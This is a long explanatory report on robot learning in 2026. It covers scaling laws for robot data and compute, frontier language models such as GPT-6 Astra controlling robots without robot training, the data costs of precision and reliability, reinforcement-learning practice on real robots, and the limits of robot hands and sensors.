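Wang and colleagues kept model size fixed and enlarged the robot pretraining data. They started with part of Open X-Embodiment, then added recordings from other real robots, simulated recordings, and finally recordings that describe movement by joint angles rather than gripper position. After each pretraining run, they trained the policy on 50 demonstrations of each RoboCasa task.

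| Pretraining data | RoboCasa success |
|---|---|
| None | 45.1% |
| Open X-Embodiment only | 54.7% |
| Plus other real robots | 48.8% |
| Plus simulation | 49.6% |
| Plus joint-angle recordings | 50.0% |

Pretraining on any of the mixtures beat no pretraining, but the smallest mixture worked best. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger mixtures' worse results to interference between robots with different bodies and controls. They had already reduced the mismatch by expressing movements relative to the gripper, so that "two centimetres forward" means the same thing wherever a robot's base stands.

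A shortage of training compute could also have contributed. The standard schedule runs for 240,000 steps of 256 examples, or about 61 million examples in total, while the full mixture has 180 million. If all the mixtures used that schedule, the policy saw only about a third of the largest one, and each added recording took the place of one from Open X-Embodiment. A larger model or a longer run might have used all the data without the loss, but Wang and colleagues didn't vary model size or training length.

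### Splitting compute between model and data

A team with more compute can enlarge the network, process more data or do some of both. Compute-optimal allocation is the split that gives the lowest error for a given budget. It follows from two formulas in the first section, one for error (L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b) and one for training compute (C = 6 × N × D). At the best split, shifting a little compute from the model to the data would raise the model term by exactly as much as it lowered the data term. As the budget grows, this gives

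best N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and best D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

where ∝ means "grows in proportion to". If extra data reduces the error only slowly, b is small and most of the new compute should go to data. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow about equally, with both exponents near 0.5.

*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports these exponents for policies trained on 8.6 years of recorded play to imitate people playing a video game. The best split depended on whether the policy cut each image into 540 tokens or compressed it into a single list of numbers.

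| Image representation | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Best use of 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 tokens | 0.32 | 0.68 | 4 times the model, 23 times the data |
| One list of numbers | 0.66 | 0.34 | 21 times the model, 5 times the data |

A network that reads 540 tokens does about 550 times as much calculation for each action as a network of the same size that reads one list of numbers. This lets even a small network represent complicated behaviour, so it keeps improving for longer as data accumulates. It also learns little from each moment of play, because only the 16 action tokens out of every 556 count towards the training error.

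The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the two rows use different fitting methods. When the researchers applied the first row's method to the second version, they got exponents of 0.47 and 0.53, close to an even split. Most VLAs read images as hundreds of tokens, so they may resemble the first row, but unlike the game policies, they start from pretrained backbones.

For robots, the larger problem is that the calculation assumes unlimited new data. A robotics team that follows the first row needs 23 times as many recordings to make good use of 100 times the compute. If it has no more recordings, it can only enlarge the network or repeat the data, and the best split no longer applies.

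### A compute law tested beyond its own data

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) measured the effect of increasing compute while keeping the robot data fixed. It uses a world model rather than a policy that copies people. A frozen encoder turns camera images into features, and the world model predicts how a given movement will change those features. To control the robot, a planner tries many sequences of movements in the world model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

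The team trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public datasets, with about 6,700 hours of recorded movement from 12 kinds of robot. They fitted the lowest error at each level of compute with this formula:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

When γ is zero, the formula is an ordinary power law. When γ is positive, the error approaches its floor faster and faster as compute grows. Zholus and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. On recordings from a real robot, where the errors were about 0.22, the predictions were off by 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law.

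The two formulas differ much more in their predictions of how far the error can still fall. The better one has a floor of 0.218, only about 0.005 below the error of the largest training run. The ordinary power law has a floor of 0.182, about 0.037 below that run's error, which leaves about seven times as much room for improvement. A formula can therefore predict the next model's error well without establishing how far additional compute could reduce the error on the same data.

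Both floors can be lowered. The models made repeated passes through the same recordings, so E includes the error due to limited data as well as any error that no amount of data could remove. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more recordings, and more diverse ones, not just more parameters. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered the floor without any new data.

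Some skills appeared only above a certain level of compute. In simulation, the arm learned to reach a position at about 10^20 operations and to move while holding an object at about 3 × 10^20. Getting round an obstacle took between 10^21 and 10^22 operations, and no model trained with less than about 10^22 could push an object towards a target. The obstacle result also depended on the training method. With two-step prediction, a model with 300 million parameters often beat one with a billion, and larger models were consistently better only with ten-step prediction.

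On a real arm, success at lifting an object rose from 30% with 4 billion parameters to 50% with 8 billion, while success at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere rose only from 21% to 27%. These results partly support the compute explanation, but the compute thresholds are low, with the highest at a ten-thousandth of a frontier-scale run of 10^26 operations. The largest run used 9.5 × 10^22 operations, and a frontier laboratory could use a thousand times as many. If the better formula still holds at that scale, the extra compute would cut the prediction error by only about 2% without new recordings.

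## How well do general language models control robots without robot training?

The experiments in the previous section kept the robot data fixed while the model or the compute grew. Other researchers have left out robot training entirely. They give a general language model camera images, ask it where the gripper should go next, and use ordinary software to move the arm there. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot this way and ranked above 40 policies built for robots. But it failed in more than three-quarters of its trials and did worst on tasks that need precision.

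### Naming one position at a time

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. On each of up to 100 turns, the model receives three camera images, the position of both grippers and a written record of the attempt so far. It replies with a line of text that gives a target for one or both grippers as three coordinates in metres, three angles, and how far to open the fingers. Fixed software checks that the arm can reach the target, calculates the joint angles and carries out the movement. The next turn starts with new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from its target.

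Nothing in this loop is trained on the robot. The language model is frozen, and the loop has no trained action generator like the one Yu and colleagues used. Astra has to express every movement as numbers in text and estimate distances from images that have no depth measurements.

The feedback gives the model a chance to correct itself. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues reversed the robot's coordinate axes without explaining the change. After an unexpected movement, Astra wrote that it had mixed up forward and back, and it eventually picked up the scissors. It succeeded in four of eight trials with reversed axes, and in all eight when the camera images were upside down. Both tests used eight layouts that Astra could already solve, and the altered limits in the description of its controls may have hinted at the change in the axes.

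### First place on RoboDojo

Astra and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, each made 50 attempts at every task, or 2,100 in total. Astra averaged 22.48%, while the highest-ranked robot policy, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.88% with the same arm-control software, and DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.92% in a shorter test of 420 attempts, so that software alone can't explain Astra's result.

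| Category | GPT-6 Astra | Best robot policy in that category | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 32.3% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 20.4% | 0% |

The overall figure weights all categories equally, and Astra ranks first because of the open-ended tasks, such as picking out the object that an instruction describes. Without that category, DM0.5 would lead with an average of 23.7%, compared with 20.4% for Astra. On precision tasks, 18 of the 40 robot policies did better than Astra.

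The contrast is sharper for individual tasks. Astra lined up blocks in 50% of trials and solved an equation in 40%, while no robot policy completed either task. But it never inserted a set of tubes, which DM0.5 did in 59% of trials, and it built a tower in only 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best policy. Astra earned no points for plugging in a charger, not even for partial progress, and the four strongest robot policies earned at most 4 out of 100.

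The comparison also favoured the language models because they received, besides the official instruction, a description of each task and the steps that earn points, taken from RoboDojo's documentation. Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun the robot policies with this text. The text described no movements, so it probably helped more with understanding a task than with carrying it out. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't measure how much material about the benchmark was in Astra's training data.

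Giving Astra an example of a successful attempt didn't help. In 340 matched trials, it succeeded in 22.9% with no example, 17.9% after seeing images and gripper positions from a successful attempt in a different layout, and 12.9% after reading a description of one. On the 15 tasks it had never solved in these trials, the examples produced 2 successes in 300 attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra can often already work out what to do but can't do it accurately enough. Another possibility is that it copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new layout. By contrast, Generalist's GEN-1.5, which was trained on physical data, can learn a short task from a single demonstration.

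Other simulated tests have found a similar pattern. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 trials (92%) on tasks that require remembering earlier events. The best trained policy on the leaderboard reached 61%, or 76% with nine times as much training data. Astra also inserted a peg in 92% of trials, so it can do some kinds of insertion. In *Atomic Policy* (2026), Astra scored 98% at pushing blocks across a flat surface, compared with 86% for a system of trained skills. On tasks that needed precise and timely grasps, Astra scored 52% and the trained system 60%, although a gap that small could be chance in 50 trials.

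Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Of the 33 trials they kept, one, a bowl-stacking task, succeeded completely, and all three attempts to insert a charger failed. Because these trials are a selected sample, they don't give a reliable success rate. They do show that software that checks only whether an arm can reach a target isn't enough to prevent damage.

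### Nine models on a real robot

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. The team tested each model at one or more settings, with 20 trials per task and a limit of 40 actions per trial. They also added safeguards that kept the arms within their operating limits and capped how far they could move in a single action.

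Each completed stage received partial credit. Putting one of three objects in the safe scored 25%, and putting in all three and closing the lid scored 100%. GPT-6 Astra graded the trials from video, and a stage counted even if the robot later undid it.

The best average scores were 45 to 48%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 48.4%, a negligible 0.13 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These scores mostly reflect partial progress, and full completion was rare on most tasks. Bowl stacking was an exception, with the five stronger models finishing it in at least 70% of trials and the other four in at most 25%. In 180 attempts to stand up two fallen bottles, the robot raised one bottle six times and never raised both. The bottles were near the limit of its reach, so the set-up explains part of that failure.

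Leet and colleagues fitted a trend line to the models that set a new record on release. They estimate that the best score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. If Gemini 4 Argon's narrow record was luck, the estimated doubling time drops to about 42 days. The trend can't continue for long on this test, because a score of 48% can double only once more. It also covers only four months, and the study has no specialised policy on the same robot for comparison.

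Much of the improvement came from wasting fewer actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its attempts to grasp, compared with 32 to 39% for three of the stronger models. The stronger models also learned to check a grasp by lifting the object, because the gripper's reading was the same whether it held a bowl's thin wall or nothing. The fastest model's speed rose from 12 stages an hour in July to 54 in September, and the lowest cost per stage fell from $2.36 to $0.38. No model was best on every measure. The fastest setting cost $4.51 per stage, and Gemini 4 Argon took so long to respond that motors holding up an arm sometimes overheated.

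### What more time buys

Leet and colleagues limited the number of actions because a robot that needs hundreds of them would be of little practical use, but they expect a higher limit would raise completion rates. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Astra up to two hours per trial. Astra also had depth measurements from a wrist camera and could write and run programs during the task, for example to calculate an object's position.

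| Real task | Successes | Average time | Average model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 8 of 10 | 37 minutes | $17 |
| Build a block pyramid | 10 of 10 | 22 minutes | $12 |
| Build two block towers | 10 of 10 | 21 minutes | $10 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28 minutes | $15 |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 minutes | $21 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 minutes | $8 |
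| Fold a towel, one fold after another | 5 of 5 | 51 minutes | $24 |
| Fold both ends of a towel at once | 3 of 5 | 21 minutes | $7 |

The times and costs cover successful trials only. In one 49-minute assembly run, the arm moved for less than a quarter of the time, while planning and reasoning took more than two-thirds. A faster version let Astra request several movements in one reply. This version succeeded in 24 of 25 trials across five of the tasks, with average times ranging from 4 to 17 minutes per task.

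GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the weaker models under the 40-action limit, but in this study it succeeded in all five trials of a simpler assembly task. The tasks differ, but the result suggests that a low score in one study may reflect the time and tools available as well as the model's ability.

Reacting during the task also mattered. Jia and colleagues compared Astra with a system that writes and refines a robot program in advance, then runs it unchanged. That program built the pyramid in all 25 simulated trials but in only 1 of 10 real ones. Astra, which adjusted its actions during the task, succeeded in all 10 real trials.

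### Do the models misjudge the task or the position?

In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark that scores different abilities separately. Unlike the RoboDojo team, they gave the models no extra text about each task. The table compares the models with four leading robot policies, and the scores include partial credit.

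| Ability | Language models | Robot policies |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 86–99% | 82–90% |
| Spatial reasoning | 69–83% | 47–74% |
| General manipulation | 39–47% | 63–66% |
| Coping with changed conditions | 70–80% | 68–87% |

Two robot policies came first and second overall, ahead of every language model. All four language models scored lowest on general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and using two arms together. Astra also failed in separate attempts to plug in a network cable and to stack bowls with multi-fingered hands.

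All four models scored zero at stacking bowls with ordinary grippers too, because they kept failing to grasp the rim. The same four models had stacked real bowls in at least 70% of Leet and colleagues' trials, but the two tests used different robots, bowls and controls, so neither result measures bowl stacking in general. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot agents running on GPT-6 models, notes that Claude models' performance on robotics tasks also depended strongly on how researchers connected them to the robot.

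Huang and colleagues attribute most of the manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how to handle objects. When they told Astra how to grasp a pot, it gripped the handles better and held the pot more steadily. This is a single case, and other researchers attribute more of the failures to inaccurate positions.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) asked Astra to state the purpose of each movement and then classified its failures across 12 benchmarks. The robot acted on the wrong object in only 0.2% of failed movements. The study judged each movement against the purpose Astra had stated, so this low figure doesn't show that Astra almost always understood the task. If Astra had planned to pick up the wrong cup and the robot had done so, the movement would have counted as a success.

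The most common failure was a bad grasp. Three in five bad grasps happened as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too high or off to one side. Astra recovered from 58% of all its failures, but from only about a third of those in which it had failed to line objects up. Astra also classified the movements itself. Its labels for whether a movement had succeeded matched people's in 79% of 400 cases, and in over 90% after the people reviewed the disagreements. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, classified movements about as accurately, but Du and colleagues didn't test it at controlling robots.

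*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about position. It changed one part of the set-up at a time on 20 simulated tasks, with three trials of each. Sharper images raised Astra's success rate from 65% to 83%, and removing the wrist camera cut it from 65% to 30%. When Astra was asked to estimate the positions of objects, its average error fell from 14 to 9 centimetres with the sharper images, and by a similar amount with more reasoning. In failed grasps, the gripper was 11 centimetres from its target on average, which is about the same as the error in the estimates.

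Making Astra specify the details of each movement lowered its success rate, from 43% to 20% when it had to work out joint angles without the usual software. Wu and colleagues conclude that Astra succeeds mainly because it can tell where things are, not because it has learned how robots move. With 60 trials per setting, a difference of a few percentage points could be chance, but these gaps are large. Astra might also have failed more often with joint angles because it struggled with the calculation itself.

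Their final system succeeded in 83.3% of trials on all 120 tasks of the RoboLab benchmark, compared with 57.1% for the best previous system, which also used Astra, and 42.9% for the best robot policy. The comparison is weaker because the team had tuned the system on 20 of these tasks and because it includes a robot-trained VLA that proposes movements for Astra to correct. On those 20 tasks, success was 90% without the VLA and 97% with it, so most of the ability came from Astra. On a real robot, the system succeeded in all ten trials of stacking blocks and packing fruit, but in only five of ten that involved a small tap switch or the narrow opening of a vase.

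### Which general abilities predict robot skill?

Outsiders can't train commercial models at a range of sizes, so *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares finished ones. Its "observational scaling law" uses scores on public tests to predict how well a model will control a robot. The researchers tested six models on 18 RoboDojo tasks, first without practice and then for up to 17 more rounds. After each round, the model received its score and the reasons it had failed, and could revise its notes and programs.

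Astra eventually solved 15 of the 18 tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 13, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher than Astra on two coding tests, so programming ability alone doesn't explain the difference. The models ranked in nearly the same order on spatial reasoning tests as on first attempts at the tasks, with a correlation of 0.94. Perception test results correlated just as strongly with final performance and recovery from failure. Coding test results had the weakest correlation with every measure, at 0.37 or less.

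With only six models, a correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. Li and colleagues compared four groups of tests with five measures of robot performance, so one or two of the 20 correlations could be high by chance. They also counted a task as solved if the model succeeded once, in a layout it had practised. Still, the result fits Wu and colleagues' experiments, which provide stronger evidence of cause and effect because they changed what the model could see.

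### How much of this comes from compute?

If Astra had no robot data, its results would show that training on other material can teach much of what robots lack, including recognising objects, judging roughly where they are and recovering from mistakes. That would weaken the simplest version of the data explanation, in which every skill has to come from robot recordings. It would also give some support to the compute explanation, because general training uses the most compute.

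OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many operations it took to train Astra, though its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a month of training would take about 10^26 operations, or 1,700 times Epoch AI's estimate for π0.5. But the speed and the month are assumptions, and nobody can say what share of the training helped with robots, because it also taught Astra to write software and do mathematics.

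The rapid progress since July is also hard to attribute to compute alone. In 100 days, training compute for frontier language models rises about 1.5-fold at Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, while robot scores would rise 3.6-fold at the rate Leet and colleagues measured. Scores on tests with a fixed number of actions can jump when a model becomes slightly more accurate, so a modest increase in compute might have a large effect. Better algorithms and more training on images or computer use could have the same effect, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

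OpenAI also hasn't said whether Astra's training included robot data. *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret*, a report from the technology news site Gizchina, describes about 100 people recording robot-arm movements for the company, but it doesn't establish that any recordings went into Astra. Astra did poorly when it had to work out joint angles, which suggests that it hadn't trained heavily on that kind of movement, but it could still have learned from recordings of gripper positions or from videos of robots. "Without robot training" is therefore certain only in the sense that nobody adapted the model to the robot for the tests.

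A far smaller model can learn much of the skill from a large one. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on 5,658 successful simulated attempts by Astra. On two sets of simulated tasks absent from this training, Qwen3.6's success rate rose from 1% to 58% and from 8% to 62%, compared with Astra's 71% and 83%. So even if acquiring the skill took a frontier-sized training run, later robots may not need a model that large. But the smaller model still acts through the same slow loop, and it learned from Astra's successes, which are rare on precision tasks.

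## How much data do precision and reliability cost?

Plugging in a charger requires precision, because the pins have to line up with the socket, and reliability, because an employer would want the plug to go in nearly every time. When researchers tightened the fit in simulation, the number of demonstrations a policy needed rose very steeply. Better camera views and clearer demonstrations helped. Practice on the real robot can also raise the success rate quickly, especially if the policy has already learned from demonstrations.

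### What 99% means at work

Suppose a robot does 1,000 jobs a day, and a worker needs five minutes to put each failure right.

| Success rate | Failures a day | Worker's time a day | Successes in a row needed to confirm the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | about 30 |
| 99% | 10 | 50 minutes | about 300 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 5 minutes | about 3,000 |

At a 90% success rate, one robot takes up more than one person's full shift. At 99%, the rate Generalist reports for GEN-1 on three tasks, one person could look after about nine such robots, and at 99.9% about 96. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer that employs a remote team to intervene when its order-packing robots need help. The customer says newer models tire the team less.

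The last column shows how many consecutive successful trials would establish the rate with 95% confidence. At three minutes per trial, confirming a 99.9% success rate would take 150 hours, so studies with 10 to 50 trials per policy can't confirm that rate.

Jobs with many steps are harder still. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 90% of the time, unless the robot can recover from its mistakes. For the job to reach 99%, each step has to reach 99.9%.

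### Two laws for precision

In *The Curse of Precision*, a team at Tsinghua University measured how much data precision requires. They trained more than 100 policies on three simulated tasks and varied the tolerance, which is how much error a task allows. In the peg and block tasks, the policy received images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and a script with access to every object's exact position generated the demonstrations. In the ball task, the policy received positions instead of images, and the demonstrations came from another policy trained by trial and error.

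| Task | What the tolerance measures | Range tested | Exponent, tightest | Exponent, loosest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a square peg | Clearance between peg and hole | 4–10 mm | −0.19 | −0.72 |
| Stack two slender blocks | Half the width of the base | 4–10 mm | −0.06 | −0.26 |
| Roll a ball to a target | Radius of the target | 35–200 mm | −0.07 | −0.50 |

The exponents come from the first of the team's two laws. At any given tolerance, the failure rate falls as a power of the number of demonstrations:

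log(failure rate) = a × log(N) + b

N is the number of demonstrations, a is the exponent and b is a fitted constant. With a peg clearance of 10 mm, cutting failures tenfold takes 10^(1/0.72), or about 25 times as many demonstrations. With a clearance of 4 mm, it takes 10^(1/0.19), or about 180,000 times as many. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used amounts such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 demonstrations. It is also sensitive to rounding, since an exponent of −0.185 would make it about 250,000 and −0.195 would make it about 130,000. The experiments do support the weaker claim that extra demonstrations help much less when the fit is tight.

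The second law gives the number of demonstrations needed to reach a chosen success rate at tolerance P:

log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

Here m and n are constants for that success rate. The limit c is the tightest tolerance the system could reach with unlimited demonstrations, and the team used the same c for every success rate on a task. For peg insertion, c is 2.35 mm.

Converting this formula into numbers of demonstrations requires knowing the base of the logarithms, and only base 2 gives plausible results with the published constants. For 1,000 demonstrations at 10 mm, where b is 5.08, the first law gives a failure rate of 23% in base 2. Natural logarithms would give an impossible 111%, and base 10 is far worse. The two laws also give similar results in base 2. Reaching 90% success at 4 mm would take 25 million demonstrations under one and 29 million under the other, while natural logarithms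 would give 220 million and 57 billion.

In base 2, m / (P − c) is the number of times the required demonstrations double from a baseline of 2^n. For 50% success at peg insertion, m is 8.59 and n is 7.62, so the baseline is about 200 demonstrations. A clearance of 10 mm is 7.65 mm above the limit c, which adds 1.1 doublings. A clearance of 4 mm is 1.65 mm above it, which adds 5.2. Each time the distance to c halves, the number of doublings itself doubles, so the demand for data rises steeply near the limit.

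| Peg clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |
| 3 mm (not tested) | 1.9 million | 3 × 10^15 |

### Is there really a limit?

Most of the large numbers in that table are extrapolations, and so is much of the evidence for c. The team used the first law, rather than training policies on millions of demonstrations, to estimate how many demonstrations each success rate would need, then fitted the second law to those estimates.

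For 50% success, the estimates run from about 350 to 5,300 demonstrations, fairly close to the numbers the team trained on. A plain power law fits these estimates about as well as the law with a limit. In the plain law, the number of demonstrations rises roughly as the cube of the precision, so halving the clearance takes about eight times as many. For 3 mm, it predicts about 10,000 demonstrations, while the law with a limit predicts 1.9 million. The law with a limit fits clearly better at 90% success, but the estimates for tight clearances at that level lie far outside the data. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the steep rise between 10 and 4 mm than for the limit at 2.35 mm.

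The experiments were also limited to simulation and to one learning algorithm, Diffusion Policy. Each point on the curves comes from a single training run, and its score is the average of the three best results during that run, which probably inflates it a little.

### What moves the limit

Even if c isn't a hard limit, it usefully summarizes how soon a task becomes difficult for a system as the fit tightens. The team changed one part of the peg task at a time and refitted c each time. Removing the wrist camera raised c from 2.35 to 3.85 mm. Without that camera, a 4 mm clearance would be almost at the limit, and more recordings from the fixed camera would hardly help.

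Changing the demonstrator lowered c to 1.27 mm, although the new demonstrator failed more often. The original script stopped at the mouth of the hole and made two small corrections before pushing the peg in, while the replacement went straight in. At 5 mm, the original succeeded about 98% of the time and the replacement only about half the time, but the team kept only the replacement's successes. The team thinks the original script made the right action ambiguous. Nearly identical images came before different movements, depending on how many corrections the script had already made, so the policy couldn't determine which movement should come next. Collecting the clearer demonstrations took more attempts, but the policy learned more from them.

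Making the task more uniform, by varying only the objects' positions and not their sizes or angles, lowered c further, to 1.00 mm. That helps explain why factories can automate precise work that a robot would fail at in a home.

None of these changes involved more compute, but the ball task shows that the network still has to be large enough. With a standard action generator, success stayed low and didn't improve predictably with more demonstrations, but the power law appeared with a much larger generator. Training the larger network still took little compute compared with other AI systems. A typical run in the study took about 20 hours on one A100 chip, or at most 2 × 10^19 operations.

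Robots can also work far below 2.35 mm with other methods. *InsertAnything* (2026) describes policies that learned insertion by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations, and used force feedback. On real robots they handled clearances down to 0.02 mm, and one policy succeeded in 95% of trials across eight tasks it hadn't trained on. Progress on precision has been uneven. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index of robot policies, found no measurable gain on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then, over the next three months, a 21-fold rise in the leading policy's odds of outscoring its rivals.

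### Learning from the robot's own attempts

The laws above apply to imitation, but people also need practice to become reliable. The robotics equivalent of practice is reinforcement learning, in which a policy attempts a task, receives a score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to good scores. This also gives the policy data about the situations its own mistakes lead to.

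It is hard to work out which of a robot's actions caused a success or failure. Physical Intelligence's post on *π∗0.6* gives the example of a robot that can't lock a coffee holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the holder at the wrong angle much earlier. Blaming the last movement before the failure would teach the robot to change the wrong action.

The method behind π∗0.6, called Recap, handles this with a value function, a second network that looks at the current situation and predicts how many steps remain until success. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps. The value function then gives each action an advantage, which measures how much the action helped:

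advantage = steps predicted before − steps taken − steps predicted after

Suppose the network predicts 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The robot has saved 30 steps, so the advantage is +30. If a bad grip raises the prediction to 420 instead, the advantage is −70, even though the attempt hasn't failed yet.

Recap labels an action positive if its advantage passes a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. It then trains the policy on all the data, with the label as part of the input. On the robot, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went well. A person can also take over during an attempt to show how to recover, and Recap labels all these corrections positive. After each round of attempts, Recap retrains both networks from their pretrained versions on all the data collected so far for the task.

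*π∗0.6* reports the amount of practice for three tests, each with two rounds.

| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | Over 90% success, 50% more items per hour |
| Assemble and label boxes | 600 alone, 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |
| Fold one T-shirt, collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

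Practice roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and more than doubled the jobs completed per hour. Under the first precision law, halving failures by imitation would take 2.6 times as many demonstrations at an exponent of −0.72, and 38 times as many at −0.19. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and Physical Intelligence didn't test what the same hours of extra demonstrations would have achieved. Two other reinforcement learning methods given the same practice data did much worse on the T-shirt task, so the gain came from how Recap used the data as well as from having more of it.

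A success rate of 90% still means 100 failures in 1,000 jobs. The company ran its espresso robot for a whole day and had another robot assemble 59 boxes for a chocolate factory, but that is far too few boxes to establish 99% reliability.

### Practising only the last millimetre

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), from Physical Intelligence, concentrated practice on the hardest few seconds of a task.

 

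The VLA was first adapted to each task with 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations and then frozen. It handles the easy parts, such as picking up a cable. For the critical 5 to 20 seconds, a small network edits the VLA's proposed movements, and another small network scores the edits. Both work from a compressed summary of the VLA's internal features, which keeps them small enough to learn during the practice session.

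The four tasks were driving a small screw, threading a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a charger. Practice used between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data per task. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA was already fairly reliable with the charger and the Ethernet cable, but practice made the critical phase about three times as fast.

According to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the median Ethernet insertion took 66 time steps (1.3 seconds) after practice, compared with 146 (2.9 seconds) when people steered the robot and 228 (4.6 seconds) for the VLA alone. The robot had learned to press on the connector and wiggle it, which nobody had demonstrated. However, a policy that only imitated the human corrections succeeded about as often as the practiced one, so the clearest benefit of practice on this task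 was speed.

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains in success. Starting from π0.5, the robot practised eight real tasks, including flipping a model egg with a spatula and plugging in a string of lights. After an average of 19 minutes of practice per task, it succeeded in all 30 test trials of every task. Policies trained only on demonstrations averaged 20.5 successes out of 30, and policies that also imitated human corrections averaged 22.1, so learning from the outcomes of practice made a large difference.

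Thirty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, which would mean almost 100 failures a day for the robot with 1,000 jobs. Together, the 240 successes suggest an average failure rate below about 1.2%, but the failure rate on one task could be much higher than on the others.

The robots in these studies still needed demonstrations as well as practice. Dong and colleagues collected demonstrations until a policy succeeded about 40% of the time, and then started practice. When they tried an earlier reinforcement learning method without a pretrained VLA on four of the tasks, it averaged 5.5 successes out of 30 and never picked up a cube. With more practice it picked up the cube in 27 of 30 trials but pocketed a pool ball in only 13 of 30, so extra robot time didn't close the gap. The earlier method had been highly reliable in its original tests, where the starting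 positions varied less. It also uses a different learning algorithm, so the lack of pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Businesses also still rely on demonstrations. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence said its partners improve their robots by recording demonstrations, training a model, testing it, and using the failures to decide what to record next.

Much higher reliability is possible when the work is uniform. 董 reports in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* that the Chinese robot maker AgiBot claims its robots carried out nearly 65,000 operations on an electronics production line over six days in 2026, with 99.99% success. That would mean six or seven failures, in a sample large enough to make the rate meaningful. But the figure comes from the company and covers one standardised setting, and AgiBot hasn't shown that practice produced it.

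Practice also takes more human time than the minutes of robot data suggest. In all three practice studies, people had to correct the robot on at least some tasks, and someone often had to reset the objects between attempts. The 15 minutes of Ethernet practice took two hours in total, mostly because of resets and other overhead, so faster chips would have shortened the session very little.

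## What do hands, sensors and motors limit?

Practice can't help a robot whose hand is too weak or too wide for the job. Other robots have a capable hand but no sensor to detect that an object is starting to slip. Information can also be lost during recording, when a device captures a person's movements but not the forces the person felt. People controlling robots remotely can do many tasks that learned policies still fail, so the robot's body is often good enough. The lack of touch data is a more serious limit, because touch can greatly improve success on tasks that depend on contact, and many recordings leave it out.

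### Brooks's case for touch

In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies were training humanoid robots on the wrong data. Figure AI and Tesla planned to teach their robots mainly from video of people at work. Video shows where the hands go but not what they feel, and human skill depends on both.

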